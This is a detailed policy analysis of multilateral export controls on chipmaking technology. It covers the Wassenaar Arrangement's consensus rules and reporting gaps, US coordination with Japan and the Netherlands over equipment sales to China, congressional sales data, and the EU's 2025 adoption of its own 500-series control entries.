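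The Initial Elements name no target country. Members try to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses, without impeding genuine civilian trade. Each government therefore judges for itself which buyers are dangerous. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a study of chipmaking equipment for China by the US Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), mentions an informal understanding that exports to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea needed special scrutiny. But Russia's representative remarked that Moscow considered Iran a "normal country" for export control purposes. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), which reviewed Wassenaar together with the regimes for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology, found that Wassenaar members had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on which countries,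 or at least which unstable regions, were of concern.

Membership does little to make trade between members easier. It gives a state no right to buy from the others, and members are supposed to be as careful about sales to each other as about sales to outsiders, although a good record can count in a buyer's favour. The Initial Elements do not require buyers to accept any particular safeguards. Members have compiled a list of the promises that governments commonly ask buyers to make, but each government chooses which to demand.

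A member that ignores its commitments faces no penalty. Other members can complain through diplomats, and GAO counted at least 34 protests that the United States made between 1998 and 2002 to 11 members of the four regimes, not including Russia. The State Department could not tell GAO whether the exports had stopped.

### How an item gets onto the lists

Wassenaar has a munitions list and a dual-use list, and chip technology is on the dual-use list. Some dual-use items are also on a Sensitive List, and a few of those are on a Very Sensitive List. Officials often call the remaining items "basic". In older texts, such as Wassenaar's *Initial Elements* (1996), basic items are tier 1 and sensitive ones are tier 2. In 2002 the dual-use list had 541 items, about three quarters of them basic.

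Members promise "extreme vigilance" over very sensitive items, but each applies its own conditions. Russia and Ukraine went further, stating in a footnote that they regarded the dual-use list only as a reference to help them select goods. The footnote also covered France until 2009.

Members revise the lists every year. Their representatives meet several times, usually in Vienna, and normally take the final decisions in December, according to *Commerce Department Imposes Controls on Five Types of ‘Emerging Technologies’*, a note by the American law firm Akin Gump. An expert group of technical specialists does most of the work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 107-235* describes part of one round, in which the experts discussed proposals on electronics, computers, telecommunications, encryption and machine tools in November 2001. In February 2002 they returned to several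 of these and also discussed sensors, lasers and the munitions list. Proposals the experts agree on go to the plenary, an annual meeting of all members under a rotating chair.

All decisions require consensus, so one objection can stop a change to the lists or the admission of a new member. As in CoCom, this makes items hard to remove as well as to add. In 2001 and 2002, most members wanted to stop controlling general-purpose microprocessors and drastically relax the limits on computers. They did not succeed, and GAO attributes part of the deadlock over computers to the United States.

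Meanwhile the United States was relaxing its own controls. Wassenaar's threshold for computers was 28,000 MTOPS, the measure of speed that CoCom members had used in the early 1990s. The United States kept this threshold in its regulations but created a licence exception for faster machines. Even for countries such as China, India and Russia, the exception covered computers of up to 85,000 MTOPS, and in January 2002 the president announced that this limit would rise to 190,000. Several members accused the United States of acting alone, but in September they agreed to raise the common threshold to 190,000. The consensus rule had kept the list unchanged for a few months, but it had not prevented a member from making the entry largely meaningless in practice.

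Russia could also block decisions. Several specialists told GAO that it had impeded consensus in the three regimes it belonged to, including on adding more information to notices of refused licences. This became a much more serious problem after 2022.

### Two chip entries from 2019

In December 2019 the members agreed on new controls for two technologies used in making advanced chips.

One entry covers software for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns. An EUV machine reflects light off a patterned plate called a mask and onto a silicon wafer. The lines it prints differ slightly from those on the mask because parts of the mask cast shadows, some light strays, and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer reacts partly at random. The software predicts these errors and alters the mask pattern to compensate.

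The other entry covers the know-how for slicing, grinding and polishing wafers 300 millimetres across to an extreme flatness, but not the wafers themselves. The deviation must be no more than 20 nanometres at any site of 26 by 8 millimetres, excluding a narrow rim. Members decided that flatness was more important than surface defects, the other common measure of a wafer's quality. They considered 20 nanometres a suitable minimum standard for making chips of the 5-nanometre generation, after allowing for the share of chips that turn out faulty.

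Like CoCom's lists, the new entries had no legal effect until governments wrote them into national law. The United States did so on 5 October 2020, in a rule BIS published in the Federal Register (2020). BIS required licences for both technologies on national security grounds, but exporters who met the conditions could use some licence exceptions.

Ten months was quick for BIS. It usually adopts a year's changes together, but this time it adopted six "emerging technologies" first, including these two, and left the rest for later. Only three and a half weeks earlier, it had published the changes from the previous plenary, held in December 2018 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation*, 2020).

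Members are supposed to adopt changes as soon as possible, but they have no fixed deadline. GAO compared how long the United States and the European Union took to adopt the changes of December 2000. The US rules of 2020 suggest that the United States had not become any faster.

| Members agreed the change | Who adopted it | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | European Union | March 2001 | 3 months |
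| December 2000 | United States | In three parts, April 2001 to March 2002 | 4 to 15 months |
| December 2018 | United States | September 2020 | 21 months |
| December 2019 (six technologies) | United States | October 2020 | 10 months |

Japan adopted the changes from all four regimes within six months. American officials told GAO that other members copied the agreed text word for word, while the United States also had to explain the purpose of each change and its effect on exporters.

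During such a gap, an exporter in one country may need a licence for something that a competitor elsewhere can sell without one, and a buyer can go to whichever member is slowest to adopt the change. The State Department said it knew of no case of a delay helping anyone obtain a controlled item. GAO replied that no regime systematically tracked when its members made changes, so the department could not show that this had never happened.

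### What members tell each other

Members reported some of their licensing decisions to each other in confidence, but only those about exports to non-members. A government that refused to license the export of a chipmaking machine to Russia, for example, had no duty to report the refusal, because Russia was a member.

| Decision | Basic items | Sensitive and very sensitive items |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a licence | Totals twice a year, with the destination country, item, quantity and reason | A separate notice for each refusal, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60, including the names and addresses of the buyer and any middlemen |
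| Approving a licence | No report | Totals twice a year, with the item, quantity and destination country |
| Approving an essentially identical sale that another member refused in the past three years | No report | A notice to all members, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60 |

Members have to report refusals only if the reasons are relevant to Wassenaar's purposes. Totals for basic items are due within 90 days of the end of each six-month period, so other governments may not learn of a refusal for about nine months. The chair of one of the four regimes told GAO that even a month's delay gave a buyer more than enough time to try elsewhere.

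Under these rules, members received very little information about chipmaking equipment. In 2002 only one type of chipmaking machine was on the Sensitive List, and all the others, including lithography machines, were basic items. If Japan refused to license a lithography machine for a factory in China, it did not have to name the factory in the totals it sent to other members. If the Netherlands then approved a similar machine for the same factory, it did not have to report anything. GAO calculated that members exchanged no information on approved exports for 97 per cent of the electronics items on the list.

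Wassenaar has no "no-undercut" rule, so a member may approve a sale that another member has refused. The three other regimes don't forbid this either, but they require a government to consult the one that refused before approving a similar sale. A Wassenaar member only has to report its approval afterwards, and only for sensitive items. The United States proposed a consultation procedure around 2001, according to the U.S. House of Representatives document, but the rules in the 2015 collection still did not include one.

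### A refused machine and its replacement

In May 1998 the United States refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell a metal organic chemical vapour deposition machine to the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute in China. Such machines can produce chips for missiles and satellites, and officials feared that the institute would use this one for military purposes. The institute bought an equivalent machine from the German company Aixtron, and the United States protested to the German government.

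Wassenaar's rules did not oblige Germany to refuse the sale. The machine was the only type of chipmaking equipment on the Sensitive List, so Germany would have had to notify the other members if it approved the sale within three years of the American refusal. The notice would have reached Washington too late to save Emcore's order.

A slow decision could have the same effect as a refusal. In 2001 the Shanghai chipmaker SMIC cancelled its order for a mask-patterning machine from ETEC, a Californian company, because the American licence was taking too long. It bought one from Micronic in Sweden instead. The US Commerce Department later allowed ETEC to sell SMIC a more advanced model. American equipment makers had named six sales that they said they had lost in such ways, and GAO verified two of them, including this one.

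A senior Wassenaar official told the auditors that a no-undercut rule was the only realistic way to relieve the competitive pressure on governments to approve sales. The rule would probably have made little difference to China's chip industry at the time, because the United States was refusing very little. Between the 1997 and 2000 fiscal years, it reviewed applications to export almost $1.6 billion of chipmaking equipment and materials to China, and refused about 0.5 per cent by value. Many American licences restricted what the Chinese factory could make and whom it could supply, but in five years US officials in China, who could carry out inspections only when the Chinese government allowed, had not inspected any of the equipment.

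GAO found that the United States was the only member that considered China's purchases of chipmaking equipment a cause for concern. European, Japanese and American officials were all licensing machines at least two generations more advanced than Wassenaar's control threshold. Between 1997 and 2000, half of the changes members made to the entries for chipmaking equipment and materials loosened or removed controls, while a third added new ones. Members had some reason to loosen controls, since chips made of gallium arsenide, once used only in aerospace and weapons, were by then common in mobile phones.

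GAO estimated that China's chip factories were 7 to 10 years behind American ones in 1986 and two years or less behind by 2002. It concluded that Wassenaar had not affected China's ability to buy chipmaking machines. Most members did not want to stop these sales, so the finding is better evidence that they disagreed about China than of what the arrangement could have done if they had agreed.

### What the auditors found in 2002

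In November 2001 GAO told the Senate that a buyer refused by one country might get the same item from another with looser controls. Its October 2002 report on the four regimes, *Nonproliferation*, examined whether members were warning each other about such buyers. Wassenaar was the only regime with deadlines for reporting refusals, and its members met them about 36 per cent of the time. The secretariat objected that it was still entering old notices into a database, and that any analysis before early 2003 would be flawed. GAO's figures also may not reflect later practice, because they end in 2001, before most members began using an electronic system that let them post notices almost immediately.

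In each of the four regimes, between 45 and 65 per cent of members had never reported a refusal. Three countries accounted for 66 per cent of the 951 notices that GAO counted. Some members may have received few applications. Others, including Australia, France and Japan, informally discouraged companies from applying for licences that they were unlikely to get. This left no formal refusal to report, so other governments got no warning about the buyer.

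The United States reported far more refusals than most members, but it also often reported them late because it waited until the exporter had appealed or given up the right to appeal. It had also failed to report 27 refusals to the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological technology. The State Department argued that it did not have to report them because it had refused those licences for other reasons, but the group's secretariat disagreed.

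Unlike members of the other regimes, Wassenaar members exchanged some information about approved sales of sensitive items. But American officials said the reported totals were too general to show who had received the goods or whether one member had undercut another.

Some members joined without being able to carry out their commitments. Argentina was a founding member in 1996 but had no controls on dual-use goods until June 2000. American officials still considered Russia's system ineffective in 2002, but some officials thought it better to have Russia in the regimes, where the other members could try to influence it.

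### The case for Wassenaar

The State Department replied that GAO had found no shortcomings that mattered for preventing the spread of weapons. It argued that members gained more from discussing front companies, brokers and suspicious buying patterns than from exchanging notices about individual licences. It also valued the consensus rule because it let the United States block proposals that might harm US interests. GAO agreed that the discussions were useful but said members needed accurate licensing data to spot suspicious patterns. A former head of Wassenaar's secretariat told GAO that there had been "no spectacular results", but that things would be worse without the arrangement.

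The Wassenaar Arrangement's most useful product is probably its control list. Governments that want to control the same technology first have to describe it in the same way, which takes specialists considerable work. Once they have agreed to measure a wafer's flatness at sites of a certain size, Japanese and American officials can apply the same test to the same know-how, even if they reach different licensing decisions. Companies also benefit because their competitors in other member countries should have to apply for licences for the same products. Members have also published guidance on harder problems, including a 2006 document on controlling technology that leaves a country without a physical shipment.

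The list influences countries outside the arrangement too. Members consider whether an applicant already uses the Wassenaar lists as a reference for its own controls, so a state that hopes to join has a reason to copy them first. The list often determined whether allied governments controlled an item at all, as the American chip industry complained in 2022.

This also made the list's gaps more important. If one member blocked an entry, most of the others would probably leave the item uncontrolled, even though the Initial Elements did not prevent them from listing it themselves. In April 2001 an American study group had recommended reforming the existing regimes step by step and supplementing them with a new framework, according to the State Department's International Information Programs office.

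## The coalition against Russia and the chip-equipment deal with Japan and the Netherlands, 2022 to 2024

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies could hardly organise an embargo through the Wassenaar Arrangement, because Russia was a member and could block any decision. The US government instead wrote its own rules and gave other governments a strong reason to adopt similar ones, without creating a new institution. A year later, it tried a looser approach with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, and secured less cooperation.

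### Similar rules in return for an exemption

The exchange over Russia, as Casey describes it, worked like this:

1. BIS required a licence to send anything on its control list to Russia or Belarus, and adopted a policy of refusing applications.
2. Through the foreign direct product rule, it extended this requirement to many goods made abroad with American technology.
3. It excused countries that committed to "substantially similar" controls under their own laws.
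4. Manufacturers in an excused country then needed only their own government's permission to sell such foreign-made goods to Russia, and did not have to ask BIS as well.

Partners also got a smaller benefit. When BIS counts the American content of foreign products going to Russia from a partner country, it leaves out parts that it controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. Neither benefit exempted American goods from US rules.

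BIS lists the excused countries, with a date for each, in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746*. Thirty-two were on the list when BIS published the Russia rules on 3 March 2022: the 27 members of the European Union, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Washington must have done most of its persuading before then. South Korea followed a week later, and Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland in April, bringing the total to 37. In February 2023 BIS added Taiwan, a major chip producer outside Wassenaar.

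The bargain resembles the "community of common controls" that the National Academies had proposed for CoCom in 1987. But in 2022 the United States was offering relief from a burden it had just created, and it decided for itself whether a partner's rules were similar enough. The list has a column for partial exemptions, which BIS could grant to a country that had copied only some of the controls, but all 38 countries on it have full exemptions.

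The exemption's effect is hard to judge because most of these governments wanted to act against Russia anyway. Casey offers one piece of evidence that it mattered. The United States, the European Union and others also restricted various goods that were not part of the exchange, without explicitly coordinating or using the direct product rule as pressure, and their controls on those goods differed. However, the controls may have differed because the governments cared less about those goods.

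The direct product rule can also suit an ally. A government may lack the legal power to impose a control itself, or may fear criticism at home and retaliation from abroad. An American rule lets it deny responsibility. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, said that some allies "love it" for this reason, while others resent the reach of American law over their companies but are too polite to say so.

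Customs officers and banks cannot easily use a control list, because it describes goods by technical specification. The United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom therefore drew up a shared priority list of goods that Russia needs for its weapons, identified by customs code, with integrated circuits in the top tier. Investigators have still kept finding Western chips in Russian missiles and drones. They cannot tell from the chip alone when it left the factory or who resold it, and some of these chips may have arrived before the war. Coalition members can stop their own exporters, but a distributor in a country outside the coalition can buy ordinary chips and send them to Russia.

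### An understanding that nobody published

Chipmaking equipment for China was a harder case because no invasion united the allies and much more money was at stake. On 7 October 2022 the United States acted without first securing its allies' agreement. It required licences to send China advanced AI chips, certain chipmaking machines, and almost anything else that would help a Chinese factory make advanced chips. Under these rules, advanced chips meant roughly processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and below, and memory chips of comparable sophistication.

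Japanese and Dutch companies could supply many of the machines that American companies no longer could. One US official conceded that the controls would lose effect if other countries did not join, according to the CSIS study of allied export law. The Dutch were reluctant, and their trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the country would make its own decision about ASML's sales, as reported in Bloomberg's *Netherlands resists US call to ban more chip-making equipment sales to China*. The Netherlands had already kept ASML from selling its EUV machines to China by not granting a licence. The dispute was over the next, less advanced generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which print through a film of water.

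In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached a deal. Rogowsky (2026), a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, writes in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* that it was a "mutual understanding" of each country's priorities and not a formal commitment. The governments declined to publish the terms, so outsiders cannot check whether later Japanese or Dutch measures met, fell short of or exceeded them.

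Secrecy had a purpose, as it had in CoCom, because Dutch officials worried that theirs would be the only EU country exposed to Chinese retaliation. China's ambassador in The Hague had warned that Dutch cooperation with the American controls would "not be without consequences". Dutch officials pressed for a European approach for the same reason.

Each ally then acted under its own law. Japan used its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July 2023. The Netherlands announced its plans in March 2023 and issued a regulation in June under an article of EU law that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. In 2023 both countries controlled items that Wassenaar does not, although CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a 2026 commentary on US export legislation, says they cannot.

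The Dutch regulation covered ASML's three best immersion machines, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. It left out two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, which can still make 7-nanometre chips. The United States closed part of this gap on its own by requiring an American licence to send the older models to certain advanced Chinese factories, on the grounds that the machines contained American parts. Members of three Dutch parties complained in parliament that Washington had taken over a Dutch decision, according to the Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China*.

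In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for the two older models, which returned decisions on exporting them to the Dutch government. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the trade minister stressed that the measure did not single out any country. The requirement did not close the Chinese market to these machines, and a Chinese factory that made older kinds of chip could still hope to get a 1980i.

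### The exemptions of December 2024

In December 2024 BIS extended the direct product rule to a broad range of chipmaking equipment made abroad and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It exempted 33 countries from the equipment rule, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea, which it had excused from the Russia rules in 2022. Malaysia and Israel, where American, Japanese and Dutch companies have subsidiaries that make equipment, were not exempt either.

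Japan and the Netherlands were exempt after adopting their own controls, much as the coalition partners were over Russia. They restricted some of the same machines as the United States, but their rules on buyers, uses and services remained quite different.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | More than three dozen types for advanced chips need a licence for any buyer in China | 23 types need a licence, whatever the destination | Specified advanced machines need a licence, with no country singled out |
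| Named buyers | Firms on the Entity List need a licence for goods under US rules | A list limited to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses | No such list, though the EU can name companies under sanctions law |
| Uses | Unlisted goods need a licence if they will help make advanced chips in China | Controls on unlisted goods cover weapons of mass destruction and military uses | Much the same, although EU law may allow more |
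| Servicing and staff | US companies and citizens need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even with foreign goods | No general equivalent | No general equivalent |

The American rule on staff had previously applied to help with weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS extended it to chips, reasoning that support for advanced chip production "could involve" support for such weapons. As a result, an American supplier needs BIS's permission to maintain machines in an advanced Chinese factory, even those it installed years ago. Chipmaking machines need constant attention from their makers, and a factory without it gradually loses its ability to compete.

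The allies probably restrict more than their published rules show. CSIS found no ally that had publicly restricted Chinese chip firms by name, the way the United States does. But its 2026 commentary describes "often discreet steps" that the Dutch and Japanese governments took, partly because of American pressure, to keep toolmakers from supplying and servicing advanced Chinese factories. A government that decides licences case by case can refuse a particular buyer without announcing it. This secrecy protects it from Chinese retaliation but makes it hard to show a sceptical American Congress that it is doing its share.

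The widest gap concerns machines that every chip factory needs, whether it makes advanced or older chips. The United States restricts these machines only for particular buyers, not for China as a whole, because it did not intend to restrict the production of older chips. A company on the Entity List that cannot get an American etching machine may therefore be able to buy a comparable one from Japan.

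### What the toolmakers sold

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, published in October 2025 by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, contains the most detailed evidence on these sales. The bipartisan committee spent 11 months collecting data from the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment, which together have an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the market: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML. The Dutch trade minister raised no objection to the inquiry and told the Tweede Kamer in December 2024 that members of Congress were free to question private companies.

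The committee found that the five companies earned $38 billion from China in 2024, which was 39 per cent of their combined revenue and 66 per cent more than in 2022. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) reports that China's share of revenue was 44 per cent for Tokyo Electron and 36 per cent each for ASML and Applied Materials. According to Rogowsky, China had brought in only about 15 per cent of ASML's revenue in the years before the 2023 deal. Following Washington further therefore put more than twice as large a share of ASML's revenue at risk as when the Dutch first agreed to cooperate.

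These totals are reasonable estimates. The committee combined figures from company fiscal years that end at different times, and used calendar-year data for one company. It converted euros and yen at a single rate for the whole period, so currency swings do not distort the growth figures, but the dollar totals depend on the rate it chose. It took the companies' numbers as accurate and has not published the underlying documents. Its charts show sales to facilities based in China, which could include factories owned by South Korean firms such as Samsung.

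To measure the effect of different national rules, the committee looked at sales to "restricted" Chinese companies. It counted a company as restricted if the company, or a known parent or affiliate, was on one of three US lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list that bars certain investments, or a Pentagon list of companies with military ties. Only the Entity List imposes export licensing, so an American seller could have made some of these sales without a licence. The committee notes that the label does not mean a sale was illegal.

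In 2024 the three American companies sold $786 million of equipment to firms that were restricted at the time of sale. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The two foreign companies' combined sales to restricted firms had more than tripled since 2022.

The trend for the American companies is less certain. According to the main text, their sales to already restricted firms fell by 56 per cent between 2022 and 2024. According to a footnote, those sales grew by 16 per cent, and the 56 per cent fall was in sales to all buyers restricted by early 2025. The committee's other figures fit the main text better, so its staff may have swapped the two definitions in the footnote.

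These shares of worldwide revenue for 2024 vary a good deal with the definition used. They exclude Applied Materials, which supplied its data in a different form.

| Companies | From buyers already restricted when they bought | From all buyers restricted by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KLA and Lam Research | 2% | 20% |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | 9% | 19% |

The left-hand column supports the complaint that allies sell where American companies cannot. The right-hand column shows no such difference, because American companies earned just as large a share of their revenue from customers of concern, most of which the US government had not yet listed. It added SwaySure and Pengxinxu, two chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei, to the Entity List only in December 2024, after the financial year had ended for four of the five companies.

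Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to firms that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all firms restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that new Chinese companies were replacing the listed ones, and that Lam sold to them while it still could. Better cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands would not have prevented these sales, because Lam is American and the buyers were not yet on the list.

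Washington also approved many sales to companies it had listed. When BIS put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List in 2020, it presumed refusal only for equipment uniquely needed for the most advanced chips. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. Another applied for 66, of which BIS approved 39 and refused five. The committee thinks the approved licences were very likely not for advanced equipment. Still, an ally that heard about the approvals might reasonably have wondered how strictly it should treat SMIC.

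Chinese orders shifted to older ASML machines when a control covered only some models. Between 2023 and 2024, Chinese orders for the restricted NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero, while orders for the older 1980i nearly tripled. China bought 26 per cent of all the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2024. (The committee calculated these shares by dividing Chinese sales from its own data by the totals in ASML's annual report.) China's share of ASML's revenue was much lower because the machines it bought were relatively cheap.

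No American company competes with ASML in lithography, its main product, so its $2.98 billion in sales should not be counted as business taken from American firms. Those sales are a concern mainly because of what China can make with the machines. Tokyo Electron, by contrast, competes directly with Applied Materials, KLA and Lam, which is why the committee singled it out.

The committee credits the controls with some success on that point. China's capacity for advanced processors has grown little since 2020 and remains a small share of the world's. US officials estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its AI chips in 2025, but one outside analysis put production of its leading model at 800,000, largely because of a stockpile of memory. China's share of older chips, for which equipment remained easy to buy, kept growing.

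### What the companies and the Dutch government replied

All five companies told the committee that they complied with the applicable export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025) also reports that the sales broke no law. This is a fair defence of the companies, but it does not answer the committee's complaint about the rules.

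Some toolmakers also disputed that they had rushed to fill a gap. They said customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023, which freed capacity to ship orders that Chinese customers had been waiting for since 2021 and 2022. If so, part of the increase was temporary. ASML added that making chips of the 3- to 5-nanometre generations on its immersion machines would also require advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that the yield would probably be too low to be economical. However, a government that wants chips for its army may accept a lower yield than a commercial firm would.

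Mark Dougherty, president of Tokyo Electron's American unit, told Reuters that the industry's sales to China had begun to fall in 2025, partly because of new regulations, and that he would welcome more coordination between the American and Japanese governments. The committee's incomplete data for early 2025 also showed ASML and Tokyo Electron selling less to restricted companies than in 2024, though still more than in 2022. The committee could not tell whether the two firms had postponed the sales.

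ASML's reliance on China has dropped since then. In October 2025 it warned that its Chinese business would fall steeply in 2026, according to AFP's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts stable profits, warns on China sales* (2025). China accounted for 19 per cent of its system sales in the first quarter of 2026, The Star reported in *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). The end of the backlog could explain much of the drop without any change in Dutch policy.

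The committee wanted controls on far more equipment, and wanted them to cover all of China rather than only named companies, because equipment sold to one Chinese factory can end up in another. It preferred that Japan and the Netherlands adopt these controls themselves. It recommended that, if they refused, BIS apply the direct product rule to both countries, which would mean withdrawing the 2024 exemptions. The committee's leaders had written to both governments in October 2024, praising their cooperation but warning that controls lose their effect if updating them takes a year or more.

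In April 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, urged the State Department to act on reports that ASML would start shipping another lithography system to China by the end of the year (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*, 2026). He regarded the machine as a way around Dutch controls.

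The Dutch government agrees with Washington that uncontrolled exports are dangerous, but disagrees about what to do about them. In May 2026 its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, replied to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (2026), a set of written questions about the MATCH Act, a US bill to bring allied controls into line with American ones. He wrote that EU law makes Dutch controls neutral between countries, that officials must judge each application on its merits, and that export control "is not an export ban". He added that each country is responsible for its own legislation. By this reasoning, the Netherlands can refuse many sales to China, but it cannot simply adopt the American presumption that it will refuse them all.

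American controls can also lead to Chinese retaliation that hurts other countries. CSIS's 2026 commentary traces one case partly to an American rule of September 2025, since delayed, that extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries. Pressure connected with the rule contributed to the Dutch government's decision to take control of Nexperia, a maker of ordinary chips. China retaliated against the company, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda factories in Mexico.

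In June 2026 Sjoerdsma went to Washington to raise the Dutch objections. He told reporters that the two countries worked together very well, but that it would be undesirable if this turned into "cooperation by force", according to Euronext's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. The United States had also used some force over Russia, but most of the 37 governments it was pushing towards an embargo already wanted one.

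## Blocked decisions at Wassenaar and the European lists that followed, 2022 to 2026

Russia stayed in the Wassenaar Arrangement after it invaded Ukraine. Members met in Vienna at the end of 2022 for their first plenary since 2019 and have met every year since. They kept revising the control lists but failed to agree on several major proposals. Allied governments wrote similar controls into their own laws, and in 2025 the EU began adding them to a common list that binds all 27 member states.

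### What passed and what did not

The chair of each plenary publishes a two-page summary of the results. The table draws on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) and the corresponding statements for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Year | New controls included | Other changes included |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Supersonic flight technology, rim-driven motors for submarines | Updated entries for high-performance computers and some lasers |
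| 2023 | Equipment for producing certain electronic components | Updated entries for high-performance electronic equipment |
| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft, know-how for making metal powders for 3D printing | A clearer entry for wafers with an added crystal layer, used in chipmaking |
| 2025 | None mentioned | Updated entries for lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment; certain temperature sensors and underwater lights removed |

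All these changes needed consensus, so Russia must have accepted them, even the new control on submarine motors. *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, a July 2026 Just Security essay calling for a new regime, therefore exaggerates when it says that Russia has vetoed updates since 2022. Members are due to meet again in December 2026.

Outsiders know less about the failures, because members negotiate in confidence and the chairs do not report rejected proposals. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, wrote in June 2026 that Russia had been vetoing new entries. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) opens with a memorandum in which officials blame "the behaviour of Russia" for the small number of changes in 2024. Neither SIPRI nor the Commission names the blocked proposals or gives Russia's reasons.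 Some might have stalled anyway. Any of the other 41 members could also have objected, and CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from late 2024, says that adding a technology can take up to three years.

The discussions still had an effect. According to SIPRI, members used Wassenaar to discuss controls on quantum computers, chip technology and industrial 3D printing, which governments later adopted on their own. CSIS's timeline shows France, Britain, Canada, Italy, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan introducing or expanding controls on some of these technologies between February and September 2024. Japan said it aimed to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement".

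### How the EU made a common list

EU members share one control list, Annex I of the dual-use regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, 2021). The Commission normally updates the list once a year by copying in what Wassenaar and the other regimes have agreed. Under Article 9, a member state can also require licences for goods that are not on the common list, for reasons of public security or human rights. The state notifies the Commission, which publishes the national lists together in the EU's Official Journal.

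National lists have a weakness in a single market. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the Commission, pointed out that goods controlled in one member state can move freely to another, which may not control them adequately, and leave the EU from there.

Article 10 partly closes this gap. Once the Commission has published a national list, other members can require licences for the items on it (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*), but this does not happen automatically. If a German factory wants to sell a used Dutch machine to China, and only the Netherlands has listed that type of machine, German officials can require a licence because of the Dutch listing. They first have to learn of the sale and tell the factory that the buyer's intended use may be a security concern.

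By 2025 France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden had all adopted national lists for emerging technologies. The law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in *EU updates dual-use control list* that the lists could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. In April 2025, the Commission recommended a procedure for coordinating them. It also wanted to add the items to Annex I so that every member state would control them.

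Article 17 lets the Commission amend the list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes or by treaty, and Wassenaar had not adopted these items. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission decided that this was enough, which implies that some of Wassenaar's members can make a commitment as members without Russia's agreement. An exporter who objected to one of the new entries might dispute that reading, for example because Cyprus is in the EU but has never joined Wassenaar.

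The EU also kept a version of the consensus rule. All 27 governments accepted the commitments, and presumably any of them could have held up the plan by refusing.

The new items have numbers in the 500s, such as 3B501, to distinguish them from entries that the regimes have agreed on. Hogan Lovells describes this "500 series" as the first group of emerging technologies on the EU list without an agreement by the regimes.

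### One machine's route onto the list

Entry 3B501.f.4 covers advanced lithography machines, including ASML's better DUV immersion machines. *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, a set of slides on the new rules, gives the wording. If a machine's light source has a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more, as in DUV immersion, it must meet two conditions to fall under the entry:

- It can print features of 45 nanometres or less.
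- Its "dedicated chuck overlay" is 1.50 nanometres or less. This measures how accurately the machine lines up a new pattern with one that it has already printed on the same wafer.

Alignment matters because a chip has many layers, and because Chinese factories use older machines to print fine patterns in several passes, each of which has to line up with the last.

The control reached the common list in these steps:

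1. In June 2023 the Netherlands used Article 9 to require licences for ASML's best immersion machines.
2. The Commission included the Dutch controls in its first published collection of national lists, as WTTL's *EU compiling national export controls lists* reported. Other members could now use Article 10 to control the same machines.
3. In May 2025 all the member states accepted the further commitments, and on 8 September the Commission adopted Delegated Regulation 2025/2003, which replaced the whole of Annex I.
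4. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had two months to object, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025). The regulation appeared on 14 November and took effect the next day.
5. On 24 November the Netherlands published changes to its own rules, backdated to 15 November, to take account of the new EU entries.

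Britain adopted similar 500-series entries from 16 December, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

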